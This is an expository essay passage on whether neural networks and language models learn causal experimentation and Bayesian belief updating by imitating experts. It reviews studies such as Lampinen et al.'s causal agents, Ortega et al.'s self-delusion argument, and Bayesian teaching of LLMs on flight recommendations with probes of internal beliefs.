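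By 2025, researchers were using Corr2Cause to test models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) still describes a significant gap in models' abilities on the dataset and looks for ways to improve generalisation. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) notes that fine-tuned models fail when the variables are renamed, and instead uses DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini with prompts that divide up the task. It compares their written reasoning with the answers of conventional models to find which steps give them an advantage. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, without extensive supervised fine-tuning, so its successes on Corr2Cause don't show that a model can learn the rule from labels.

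## Learning to experiment by watching experiments

Corr2Cause problems don't allow experiments, but a network that controls a robot or runs code can do them if it knows how. It might learn how from records of other people's experiments. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, gave a general reason to doubt this.

### Pearl's objection

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) divides causal questions into three levels. Questions of association are about what you can infer about Y from seeing X, written $P(y \mid x)$. Questions of intervention are about what happens to Y if you set X, written $P(y \mid do(x))$. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if X had been different. To answer a question at one level, you need information from that level or a higher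 one.

The lighter example shows how far apart the first two levels can be. Suppose that 30 per cent of people smoke. Of the smokers, 80 per cent carry a lighter and 15 per cent get lung cancer. Of the non-smokers, 10 per cent carry a lighter and 1 per cent get lung cancer. The lighters themselves do nothing. Then

$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{lighter}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.15 + 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.01}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.118,$$

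$$P(\text{cancer} \mid do(\text{lighter})) = 0.3 \times 0.15 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 0.052.$$

Among people without lighters the cancer rate is about 2.2 per cent, so carrying one looks dangerous. But if the health department gave everyone a lighter, the rate across the population would stay at 5.2 per cent. A survey that recorded only lighters and cancer could not show this, because its figures would be the same if lighters did cause cancer. Pearl says that passive observations alone never settle such questions, "regardless of how big the data". A system that only optimizes some property of its data, whatever the property, therefore stays at the level of association.

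People still raise this objection against language models. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) argues that a model trained only on passive text can write sentences that read like real interventions, but only because it has learned how people talk about causes.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that passive data need not be observational. Someone who reads the report of a drug trial does nothing to the patients, but the data in the report still come from an intervention. The internet contains many such reports, from scientific articles to descriptions of how somebody fixed a bug. Lampinen and colleagues therefore deny that all the training data of language models belong to the first level. This is consistent with Pearl's mathematics, since he counts randomized trials as a source of second-level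 information.

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) makes a similar point about textbooks. A sentence about what happens when someone holds one part of a system fixed is a claim about an intervention, and the people who write such sentences usually understand the system, so a model can learn a good deal of true causal information from them. But this information only covers systems that somebody has already described, and an experimenter has to learn about new ones.

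### Experiment first, then act

Lampinen and colleagues, who worked mainly at Google DeepMind, argue that an agent can learn to do this too, as long as it can intervene once its training is over. Suppose an expert faces many different systems and always proceeds in two phases. It first sets every variable in turn and watches what changes, then uses the results to reach a goal:

$$\underbrace{do(X_1 = x_1),\ \ldots,\ do(X_n = x_n)}_{\text{find out what affects what}}\ ,\quad \underbrace{do(X_i = x^{*})}_{\text{reach the goal}}$$

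The first phase is easy to copy because it is the same routine for every system. Carrying it out on a new system gives the agent all the information it needs to work out the causes. In the second phase, the agent has to choose the right action given those results, and the training records contain many examples of that.

Pearl's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent learns the new system's causes from its own experiments, not from old observations. But this shows only that the agent could succeed in principle. A network could still learn a way of using experimental results that works only on systems like those in the records.

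### Five variables and a missing link

Lampinen and colleagues built an environment with five variables, A to E, and drew a new causal graph for each episode. A variable's value is a weighted sum of its causes plus some noise, and if the total is negative, the environment shrinks it to a fifth. The agent can set any variable to 4 or −4, which gives it ten possible actions. It has five steps for experiments and is then told which variable to maximize.

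They trained a network by behavioural cloning on an expert's actions in 1,277 graph structures. D did not affect E in any of these, even indirectly. They then tested the network on graphs in which D, or a route through D, was the strongest influence on E. The network had a separate input and a separate action for each variable, so nothing in its design implied that a link from D to E would work like a link from B to E. The expert had also never had a reason to set D when the goal was E. A network that had learned the expert's habits, but not the reasoning behind them, would have avoided the right action. The link from D to E was missing from the training examples, just as sums above 57 are missing from the past examples in Kripke's puzzle.

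The network earned close to the highest possible reward on these graphs. Simpler strategies would also have earned some reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the network's actions with four of them. One strategy repeats whichever experiment gave the goal variable its highest value. Another picks the experiment that changed the goal variable the most, and reverses it if the change was downward. The other two fit regression lines to the data and choose the variable with the steepest slope, but only one of them controls for the other variables.

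The simpler strategies can go wrong. Suppose, for example, that the goal is E, D affects it with a weight of −1.5, B affects it with a weight of 0.6, and everything else is at zero. In separate experiments, the agent happened to set B to 4, which raised E to 2.4, and D to 4, which gave a total of −6 that the environment shrank to −1.2. An agent that repeats the best result will choose B again and get 2.4. So will one that looks for the biggest change, because 2.4 is larger than 1.2. An agent that has worked out how D affects E will set D to −4 and get 6.

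The trained network matched the expert's choices significantly more often than it matched any of the four strategies. This is better evidence than its reward, although it can't rule out an untested fifth strategy. In a version of the environment that didn't shrink negative totals, the simpler strategies came closer to the expert, and the network's advantage over them was smaller.

As Pearl would predict, the network did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the experiments with watching alone, in both training and testing. It also did less well on new graphs when they reduced the number of training structures from 1,277 to 428, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of overfitting, which means fitting the training examples at the expense of new cases. A network trained on graphs where every effect was proportional to its cause still achieved over 75 per cent of the best possible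 reward on graphs where this was not so. Imitation could therefore teach this network how to use experimental results, even in a kind of system it had not met, but only after a wide variety of examples.

Scientists may face thousands of variables, too many to test each one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore made a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode. A signal marked the five, and the expert experimented only on those. The training records left out some of the 252 possible sets of five. The network learned to test each marked variable once and no others, even for sets it had never encountered, and then used the results well. This kind of transfer is less impressive because the signal identified the variables to test, while scientists have to judge for themselves which ones might matter.

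### What explanations add

Another set of tasks used objects on a screen that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature mattered. In the first three trials it could experiment by using a magic wand to make an object unique in colour, say, and then picking it up to see whether it earned a reward. In the final trial it had no wand and faced several objects, each unique in a different feature.

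The network learned these tasks from an expert's demonstrations and did as well with new combinations of features as with familiar ones. It also coped with episodes harder than any in training, in which it had to transform one object and then pick up a different one to test any of the three features. But it learned much more readily if it also practised predicting explanations, such as a statement that the feature was shape and that this object was the only square. The training procedure minimized

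$$L = L_{\text{actions}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{explanations}}.$$

The explanations were something for the network to predict, like the actions. It did not receive them as input.

In a related experiment, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so it was impossible to tell from the actions alone which feature mattered. Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks to predict explanations that mentioned only shape, and others to predict explanations about colour or texture. When tested on objects that were each unique in just one feature, the networks almost always chose according to the feature in their explanations.

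This partly answers the problem that many rules fit the same examples. A teacher who can't think of every misleading cue may still be able to say why an answer is right, and a student that has to predict the reason is more likely to learn the intended rule. But explanations help only as far as the teacher understands the subject. These networks would presumably have learned a wrong feature just as easily if the explanations had been based on it.

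Lampinen and colleagues also put the wand task into words and gave it to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind had trained only to predict text. Without training it further, they gave it a prompt containing four worked episodes, in which only two of the three features ever mattered, and then an episode in which the third did. Chinchilla usually succeeded if the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, and generalized poorly if they did not. It still did far better than the 25 per cent expected by chance when the final trial included a surprise fourth object.

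This is weaker evidence about learning a method than the tests on trained networks. The expert in the prompt always tried colour, then shape, then texture, so Chinchilla could copy the experiments and needed to reason only about their results. When Lampinen and colleagues used an expert that stopped experimenting once it had found the answer, performance fell, drastically so when texture was the new feature. In that case, no example showed the expert trying texture. Chinchilla is also an old model, but it was trained only to predict text, so its success shows that text prediction alone can produce some of this ability.

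These experiments were all small. The causal graphs had a handful of variables and no loops, the expert was close to optimal, and the agent chose from a short, fixed list of actions. The supply of demonstrations was effectively endless. The agent never had to invent a measurement or notice that an important variable was missing, which are often the hard parts of designing an experiment. Lampinen and colleagues expect that agents would develop more robust strategies if they also learned from their own actions.

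### When the expert knows more than the imitator

It also helped that the expert learned about each system by experimenting in full view, so its imitator could see everything the expert's decisions were based on. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain what goes wrong when the expert's decisions depend on information the imitator can't see.

The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not the tip. The expert opens box 1 in half of the records and box 2 in the other half, and finds the prize every time.

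A network that learns these records perfectly will give each box a probability of 1/2 as the next action, which is reasonable. Suppose it then picks box 1 at random. In the records, whenever the expert opened box 1, the prize was there, so

$$P(\text{prize in box 1} \mid \text{box 1 opened}) = 1.$$

The network now predicts a prize with certainty, and it would have done the same after picking box 2. It has treated its own guess as if it were the choice of someone who knew. The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which reveals nothing about where the prize is:

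$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{open box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. With two boxes and one choice, it causes only a false prediction, but over a series of choices it can prevent the imitator from learning. They also considered five levers. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent.

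Imagine an imitator that starts with no idea, gives each lever a 20 per cent chance of being the best, and happens to pull lever 3. If it takes its own pull for an expert's, its confidence in lever 3 jumps from 20 to 60 per cent before it has seen any result. If the lever then pays nothing, its confidence drops, but only to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times (0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.75)} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

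The failed test has left the imitator more confident in lever 3 than when it started. If it had updated only on the result, and not on its own choice, its confidence would have fallen from 20 per cent to about 8. In one of Ortega and colleagues' sample runs, an imitator that updated on its own choices pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although lever 1 was the best. In a second run, an imitator that made the same mistake settled mostly on lever 2, and in a third, one found lever 1. All three imitators that treated their choices as interventions ended up pulling mainly lever 1.

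As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose keeping the expert available during training. The network makes its own choice and sees the result, and then the expert, who knows the answer, shows what it would do next. Over many rounds, the network can learn that its own choices carry no information about the expert's next move, while the results do. Recorded demonstrations don't allow this, however many there are and however exactly the network copies them. If the network opens box 1 in a case where the expert opened box 2, the record doesn't show what would have followed, and a different record that starts with box 1 may come from a case where the prize was somewhere else.

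Lampinen and colleagues cite this result without disputing it. Ortega and colleagues say that demonstrations alone are not enough in general, but demonstrations are enough in the five-variable environment. The problem also becomes negligible when the imitator's observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

This matters when training a network on real scientific work. A chemist's notebook might record that she chose a certain solvent, but not that a colleague had recommended it the day before. A language model that imitates the notebook may write down a solvent more or less at random, then treat its appearance in the text as evidence that it was a good choice. Published papers have the same gap, because they often omit the failed attempts that led to the reported experiment. A record that includes the chemist's reasons helps with this problem and also better serves the purpose Lampinen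 and colleagues had in mind.

Later work suggests other ways around the problem. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) trains a separate model to infer what the expert knew, then uses that model to estimate the hidden fact while the imitator acts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) points out that learning the structure of a task, such as the rules of a game, takes a lot of data, but a short period of later training on the agent's own experience can remove the delusion. Developers now commonly give language models some training on the models' own outputs, so Ortega and colleagues' argument applies most directly to models that have had none.

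### Copying the wrong cue

An imitator that sees everything the expert sees can still go wrong, because it may not know which of those things the expert was responding to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, identified this as a basic problem for behavioural cloning. It is a form of shortcut learning in agents that act. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside the cup. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, and then fail when somebody moves the bowl. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common case in which the cue is the expert's previous action, so the imitator learns to continue whatever the expert was doing.

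De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine had the imitator learn a policy for each of many possible sets of relevant cues, then act in the environment to find out which set was right. They confirmed this method only in fairly simple synthetic settings. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where human demonstrators looked, which give the imitator some of the information that an explanation would. For networks that predict text, *CausalNTP* (2026) finds that the most important step is to include altered versions of the examples, covering every kind of variable, so that misleading cues stop predicting the answer.

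### Language models as experimenters

Researchers have since tested whether language models can experiment without special training. Many use a task that developmental psychologists invented to study children, in which a machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave a version of it to adults and six language models. Two of the four objects were blickets. The machine lit up either when both were on it (an AND rule) or when at least one was (an OR rule). Participants could test any combination and stop whenever they liked. The table shows in how many trials participants correctly identified both the blickets and the rule.

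| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Samiei and colleagues say that even strong models generally fell short of the top human participants under the AND rule. But they defined the top participants as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and it needed about as many tests in the AND trials it solved, 10.4 compared with 11.2.

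In their experiments with people, some adults saw exactly the tests that another participant had chosen, with the same results. Under the AND rule, 45 per cent of them identified the right objects, compared with 69 per cent of those who had chosen the tests. A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12 per cent succeeded. These results don't conflict with the finding of Lampinen and colleagues, because the participants were trying to learn about one machine, not how to experiment.

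Newer tests are harder. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) treats the ordinary AND and OR rules as a baseline, because every agent it tested identified them in every run. Its extended tasks have five objects and a limit of 75 steps, so an agent can fail by answering too early or by never reaching a conclusion. *CausaLab* (2026) generates a new hidden causal system for every episode, so a model cannot succeed by remembering causal facts from its training text.

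A good score on such tests doesn't show how a model learned to experiment, since most current models have had reinforcement learning as well as imitation training. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating imitation. It uses a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and proposes other triples to find the rule. Many people guess "even numbers going up by two" and test 8, 10, 12, which fits. The rule is actually that the numbers increase, so they could go on confirming their guess forever. Testing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess.

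Eleven language models also proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that didn't when given similar puzzles. They found more rules when a prompt told them to take a property of the last triple and try its opposite. Together with another prompt borrowed from research on people, this prompt raised the average share of rules they found from 42 to 56 per cent.

Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models to behave this way without the prompt. A teacher model played 1,600 games with the "opposites" prompt, and a student given the ordinary prompt learned to reproduce the teacher's 72,000 test moves and the reasoning behind them. The records included games that the teacher lost, so the student was learning more about how to test a guess than about the answers. On rules outside the training games, students improved to about the level of a model given the "opposites" prompt.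 A small student that copied a larger teacher nearly tripled its success rate.

The habit also carried over to other tasks. The trained students did better on the blicket test than before, though not as well as models given a prompt written for that test. On difficult competition mathematics problems, with up to five more attempts after a wrong answer, the smaller student solved 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent before training. The larger student improved from 73 to 80 per cent, which could easily have been chance. On both tests, Jhaveri and colleagues compared the students only with the original models. A student trained on the teacher's ordinary games might have improved too, in which case the benefit would come from practising long reasoning in general.

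It is also unclear how good a norm the students learned. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha's 1987 point that testing cases that fit your guess is not always a mistake. If the hidden rule were "even numbers going up by two, all below 100", someone who had guessed "even numbers going up by two" could discover the error only by trying a triple that fitted the guess, such as 102, 104, 106. The hidden rules in these puzzles were mostly broad, so trying opposites usually worked. A good experimenter would choose whichever test could prove the guess wrong, but a student that had only learned to try opposites would do badly where the rules were narrow.

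## Learning to revise beliefs by copying a Bayesian model

After running a good experiment, a scientist still has to decide how much the result should change her mind. Bayes' rule is the standard way to decide this. A computer program can apply the rule exactly to small enough problems, so a network can try to learn it by copying the program. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compared language models trained this way with models trained on the correct answers. The models that copied the program did better, even though the program often guessed wrong.

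### One update by Bayes' rule

For a hypothesis $h$ and a piece of evidence $e$, the rule is

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}.$$

The prior, $P(h)$, is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior, $P(h \mid e)$, is its probability afterwards. The likelihood, $P(e \mid h)$, is the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true. $P(e)$ is the sum of the prior times the likelihood over every hypothesis under consideration.

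Imagine a travel agent whose customer wants either cheap flights or short ones. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) From experience, the agent gives "cheap" a probability of 0.6 and "short" a probability of 0.4. She offers three flights, and the customer picks the shortest, which is not the cheapest. A customer who wanted short flights would do this 80 per cent of the time, and a customer who wanted cheap ones would do it 10 per cent of the time. The agent should now believe that

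$$P(\text{short} \mid \text{choice}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.32}{0.38} \approx 0.84.$$

This posterior becomes the prior for the next choice. If the customer picks the shortest flight again, the probability of "short" rises to about 0.98. If she instead picks the cheapest and the two likelihoods are swapped, the probability returns to 0.4 because the two choices cancel out. An agent that ignored the second choice, or became certain after the first, would break the rule.

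### Five rounds of flights

The customers in Qiu and colleagues' experiment are simulated. Each one has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four features of a flight: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights. With every feature $f_i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the value of a flight to a customer with weights $\theta_i$ is

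$$r = \theta_1 f_1 + \theta_2 f_2 + \theta_3 f_3 + \theta_4 f_4,$$

and the customer always prefers the flight with the highest value. Leaving out the customer who cares about nothing, there are $5^4 - 1 = 624$ possible customers.

In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer preferred. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights without feedback. Random guessing would score 33 per cent.

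The ideal program, the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving all 624 customers the same probability. Since these customers don't make mistakes, the likelihood of a choice is 1 for customers whose weights lead to it and 0 for the others. Each choice therefore eliminates some customers and leaves the rest equally probable. The program averages the weights of those that remain and recommends the flight that scores highest with the average weights. It is right 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. It doesn't reach 100 per cent because five choices often aren't enough to determine what the customer wants.

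Eight language models did much worse without special training. The best, Llama 3 70B, reached 58 per cent after five rounds. Three smaller models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 37 or 38 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Gemma did no better with 30 rounds, or with a prompt that told it to reason step by step. Qiu and colleagues also had 720 people play the assistant, each for one of 48 simulated customers. These participants improved from 39 to 47 per cent, and when they had little evidence they tended to use simple rules, such as always recommending the cheapest flight.

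These models are now old, and current ones update their beliefs better in simple cases. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a table of past cases and asked them how probable an outcome was in a new case and what to do about it. When the cases had no features or only one, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no serious errors. With five features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made errors, mostly because their beliefs were wrong.

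### Two teachers

Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen on records of conversations between a teacher and the simulated customers. One teacher was the Bayesian Assistant, whose only information about each customer was the choices they had made so far. It was wrong about 40 per cent of the time over the five rounds. The other was an "oracle" that was given the customer's weights and always recommended the right flight. Each teacher held 6,240 conversations, ten with each of the 624 customers. The records included the teacher's recommendations but no probabilities or reasons.

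The table gives the students' accuracy after five rounds, in per cent. All of them trained only on flights.

| Model | Teacher | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | Oracle | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | Oracle | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 36 | 43 |
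| | Oracle | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian | 68 | 59 | 69 |

On flights, the Bayesian Assistant's best student came within five percentage points of its teacher. Gemma also made better use of new evidence when it learned from the Bayesian Assistant, improving from 57 to 76 per cent between the first and fifth rounds, compared with 50 to 61 per cent when it learned from the oracle.

The flight test used new flights, but all 624 customers had also appeared in training, so the other tests are more informative about transfer. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with distance from downtown, price, rating and amenities as the features, and the Bayesian Assistant scores 81 per cent there too. Web shopping is less similar, because it uses descriptions of real products and the simulated shoppers have goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt or a bed with a wood frame. The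 preferences such a shopper might have are hard to list in full, so there is no Bayesian Assistant to compare with. Models trained directly on shopping conversations scored between 81 and 84 per cent, so the students trained on flights had learned only part of what the task requires. Qwen's two students were only three points apart, which could be chance.

*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary for the general public by two of the paper's authors, suggests that such training can turn language models into agents "capable of cross-domain reasoning". The tests don't support so broad a claim. Flights, hotels and shirts are different products, but in each case the model has to work out what a customer wants from what the customer chose. None of the tests requires it to revise a belief about, say, whether a drug works. In a different experiment, described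 in the next section, a model failed to transfer what it had learned from a Bayesian teacher.

### Real customers

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as customers. The untrained models started well, because most people want cheap flights, but did not improve as they saw more choices. The trained models improved, and those trained to copy the Bayesian Assistant consistently beat those trained to copy the oracle. Accuracy was lower than with simulated customers, since people chose the flight that matched their own stated preferences only 60 per cent of the time.

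The Bayesian Assistant's students also did better with these people than the Bayesian Assistant itself, probably because the Assistant's likelihoods are all 0 or 1. If someone who wants cheap flights misreads one price, the program rules out the customer's true preference, and no later choice can restore it. In simulations where customers made random mistakes between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, the Gemma student again did better than its teacher. A program could use Bayes' rule and still recover from one odd choice if it allowed for mistakes, as the travel agent did when she gave the unlikely choice a probability of 0.1.

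### Why the less accurate teacher taught more

A student can learn to predict its teacher only from what it can see. The oracle's recommendations depend on weights that never appear in the conversation, so it is like the expert in Ortega and colleagues' example, who knew which box held the prize. The Bayesian Assistant's recommendations depend only on the flights and the earlier choices, which the student also sees.

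Suppose that the evidence so far makes it 50 per cent likely that the customer prefers flight 1, 30 per cent likely that she prefers flight 2 and 20 per cent likely that she prefers flight 3. In records of such cases, the Bayesian Assistant recommends flight 1 every time. The oracle recommends each flight as often as customers prefer it. The best its student can do is to give the flights probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an average loss of

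$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03.$$

A student that ignored the evidence and gave each flight a probability of 1/3 would have a loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Learning to use the evidence perfectly would therefore reduce the loss of the oracle's student by only 0.07, whereas it would reduce the loss of the Bayesian Assistant's student from 1.10 to zero. If the oracle's student learned the probabilities exactly, it would also recommend flight 1. The oracle therefore teaches the right lesson, but with a lot of noise, especially in the early rounds, when there is little evidence about the customer.

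If this account is right, the oracle's students should catch up when given enough data. Qiu and colleagues report that more examples brought no significant improvement, but they don't say which teacher they tried this with.

They tested two other explanations on Gemma. One was that any teacher that makes mistakes might help, by stopping the student from fitting its examples too closely. They had the oracle recommend a wrong flight at random 40 per cent of the time, about as often as the Bayesian Assistant was wrong. The student then scored only 45 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the ordinary oracle's student, so random mistakes do not help in the way that reasonable ones do.

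However, this control doesn't rule out the possibility that the student benefits from seeing customers correct the assistant. The ordinary oracle never makes a mistake, so its student sees no corrections in training, although it will receive many once it makes its own recommendations. The Bayesian Assistant's records contain many corrections. The error-prone oracle's records contain corrections too, but they also contain random recommendations for the student to copy, which could hide any benefit from seeing the corrections. A cleaner test would put wrong recommendations into the conversation without training the student to produce them.

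The other possible explanation was that the Bayesian Assistant taught well because its prior, that all 624 customers were equally common, was correct. To test this, Qiu and colleagues gave it two inaccurate priors, one matching Gemma's own initial assumptions about customers and the other the opposite. The students scored 71 and 66 per cent, below the 76 from the original version but above the 61 from the oracle. The assistant could evidently still teach students to revise their beliefs when its own initial assumptions were wrong.

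The result suggests that an AI may learn to revise beliefs better from a record of what careful scientists believed at each stage, including reasonable beliefs that later proved false, than from textbooks. Textbooks mostly give the theory that turned out to be right, as the oracle does. But the record's advantage depends on whether it contains the evidence the scientists had, and on whether they responded to that evidence well. Unlike most people's mistakes, the Bayesian Assistant's are the ones that correct updating on limited evidence produces.

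### Beliefs and choices

Recommending the right flight requires working out what the customer wants and then choosing the flight that best fits. Before training, Gemma was poor at the second step, choosing correctly only 38 per cent of the time even when Qiu and colleagues gave it the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the customer. Some of its later improvement may therefore have come from getting better at choosing flights, not at revising beliefs.

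To test the models' beliefs separately from their recommendations, Qiu and colleagues asked them questions such as how much the customer cared about price, on a scale from 1 to 5. An ordinary program then used the answers to work out which flights to recommend. With Gemma's answers, the program was right 48 per cent of the time before training and 72 per cent after training with the Bayesian teacher. Llama improved about as much. With Qwen's answers, the program's accuracy hardly changed, from 34 to 36 per cent, although Qwen's own recommendations had improved from 37 to 68 per cent. Qwen had either learned to choose well without forming beliefs about the customer or formed beliefs that it could not report.

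Sun and colleagues found a similar split with reinforcement learning. They rewarded models for good decisions in three tasks, including weather warnings and decisions about patients. The decisions improved much more than the models' reported probabilities, which might mean that the models had learned to make decisions without relying on their beliefs. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities but did not always improve the decisions as much, while rewarding good decisions and accurate probabilities together improved both.

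Qiu and colleagues likewise got their best results from teaching Gemma both the Bayesian Assistant's estimates of what customers wanted and its recommendations. Gemma's own recommendations were right 55 per cent of the time when it learned only the estimates, 76 per cent when it learned only the recommendations, and 78 per cent when it learned both. Its stated beliefs were also more accurate with both than with recommendations alone. Lampinen and colleagues' networks had similarly gained from predicting explanations, but in Qiu and colleagues' experiment the recommendations alone produced most of the improvement.

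### Looking inside the students

A model's answers can't show for certain whether it has beliefs, or whether it uses them. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), including Qiu and Linzen, examined the internal states of the same models. They require a Bayesian decision maker to act as Bayes' rule prescribes, represent the right beliefs, use those beliefs when it acts, and compute its choice from them correctly. Their main results are for Gemma.

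The test of acting correctly was how often each model recommended the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant. The Bayes-trained model did so in 84 per cent of cases and the oracle-trained model in 69 per cent, while the untrained model was close to chance. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model, as Bayes' rule requires. When the Bayes-trained model disagreed with the Assistant, it gave the Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52 per cent and its last choice 17 per cent. The oracle-trained model's errors followed the Assistant's ranking less closely, at 48 and 26 per cent. The Bayes-trained model's uncertainty also matched the Assistant's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the oracle-trained model.

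To find out what the models represent, Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to many examples, that tries to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. Here it tried to read how probable the Bayesian Assistant considered each of the five possible weights on a feature. If $p_i$ is the program's probability for a weight and $q_i$ is the probe's, the error is

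$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when they match exactly. A probe that gave all five weights the same probability would have an error of between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. For beliefs just before the final round, the lowest error was 0.25 in the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 in the oracle-trained one. For beliefs after that round, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. Probes recovered little from the untrained model. In the trained models the beliefs became readable from about the fifteenth of 42 layers onward. Both students therefore had something like the right beliefs, although neither had copied any.

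### Changing a belief

Tsvilodub and colleagues next altered the beliefs to see whether the recommendations changed. They took 500 conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant was most confident of a particular preference, such as one for long flights, and averaged the model's internal states over them. They then mixed this average, $v$, into the model's state, $s$, in a new conversation:

$$s' = 0.5\,s + 0.5\,v.$$

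They did this across eight layers and 33 consecutive positions in the text, starting where the model learns the result of the fourth round. They also worked out what the Bayesian Assistant would recommend if it held the new belief. In about a third of cases, its recommendation would change. The model's score was the average of its accuracy in those cases and its accuracy in the cases where the recommendation should stay the same. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5.

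The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77. Mixing in random numbers of the same overall size had almost no effect, so the difference came from the belief, not the disturbance. The model uses its beliefs to a considerable extent, but less reliably than a Bayesian would. When it got a case wrong that called for a new recommendation, it usually kept its old one.

The oracle-trained model scored 0.52 or 0.54 (the paper gives both figures). Tsvilodub and colleagues take this to suggest that the model doesn't use its beliefs. This evidence is weaker, because they had chosen the layers and positions that worked best for the Bayes-trained model, and the oracle-trained model might keep the beliefs it uses somewhere else. The same procedure had a smaller effect on the Bayes-trained version of Llama and almost none on that of Qwen, although a probe could read beliefs from both.

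### From belief to recommendation

The remaining requirement is to turn beliefs into a choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues took the beliefs that the probe had read from each model and used the Bayesian Assistant's formula to calculate the resulting choice exactly. For the Bayes-trained Gemma, this raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant by only 0.02, to 0.86, so the model was already choosing about as well as those beliefs allowed. For the oracle-trained Gemma, agreement rose by 0.09, to 0.78, so this model had useful information about the customer that it wasn't using in its recommendations. Llama showed the same pattern. In Qwen the gains were 0.07 and 0.06, so the Bayes-trained version had no advantage at this step.

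They also swapped beliefs between the two trained Gemmas. With beliefs from the Bayes-trained model, the oracle-trained model's score on the belief-changing test rose from 0.52 to 0.61. With beliefs from the oracle-trained model, the Bayes-trained model's score fell from 0.77 to 0.61. The Bayesian teacher seems to have improved both the model's beliefs and how it used them, since better beliefs alone did not raise the oracle-trained model's score to 0.77.

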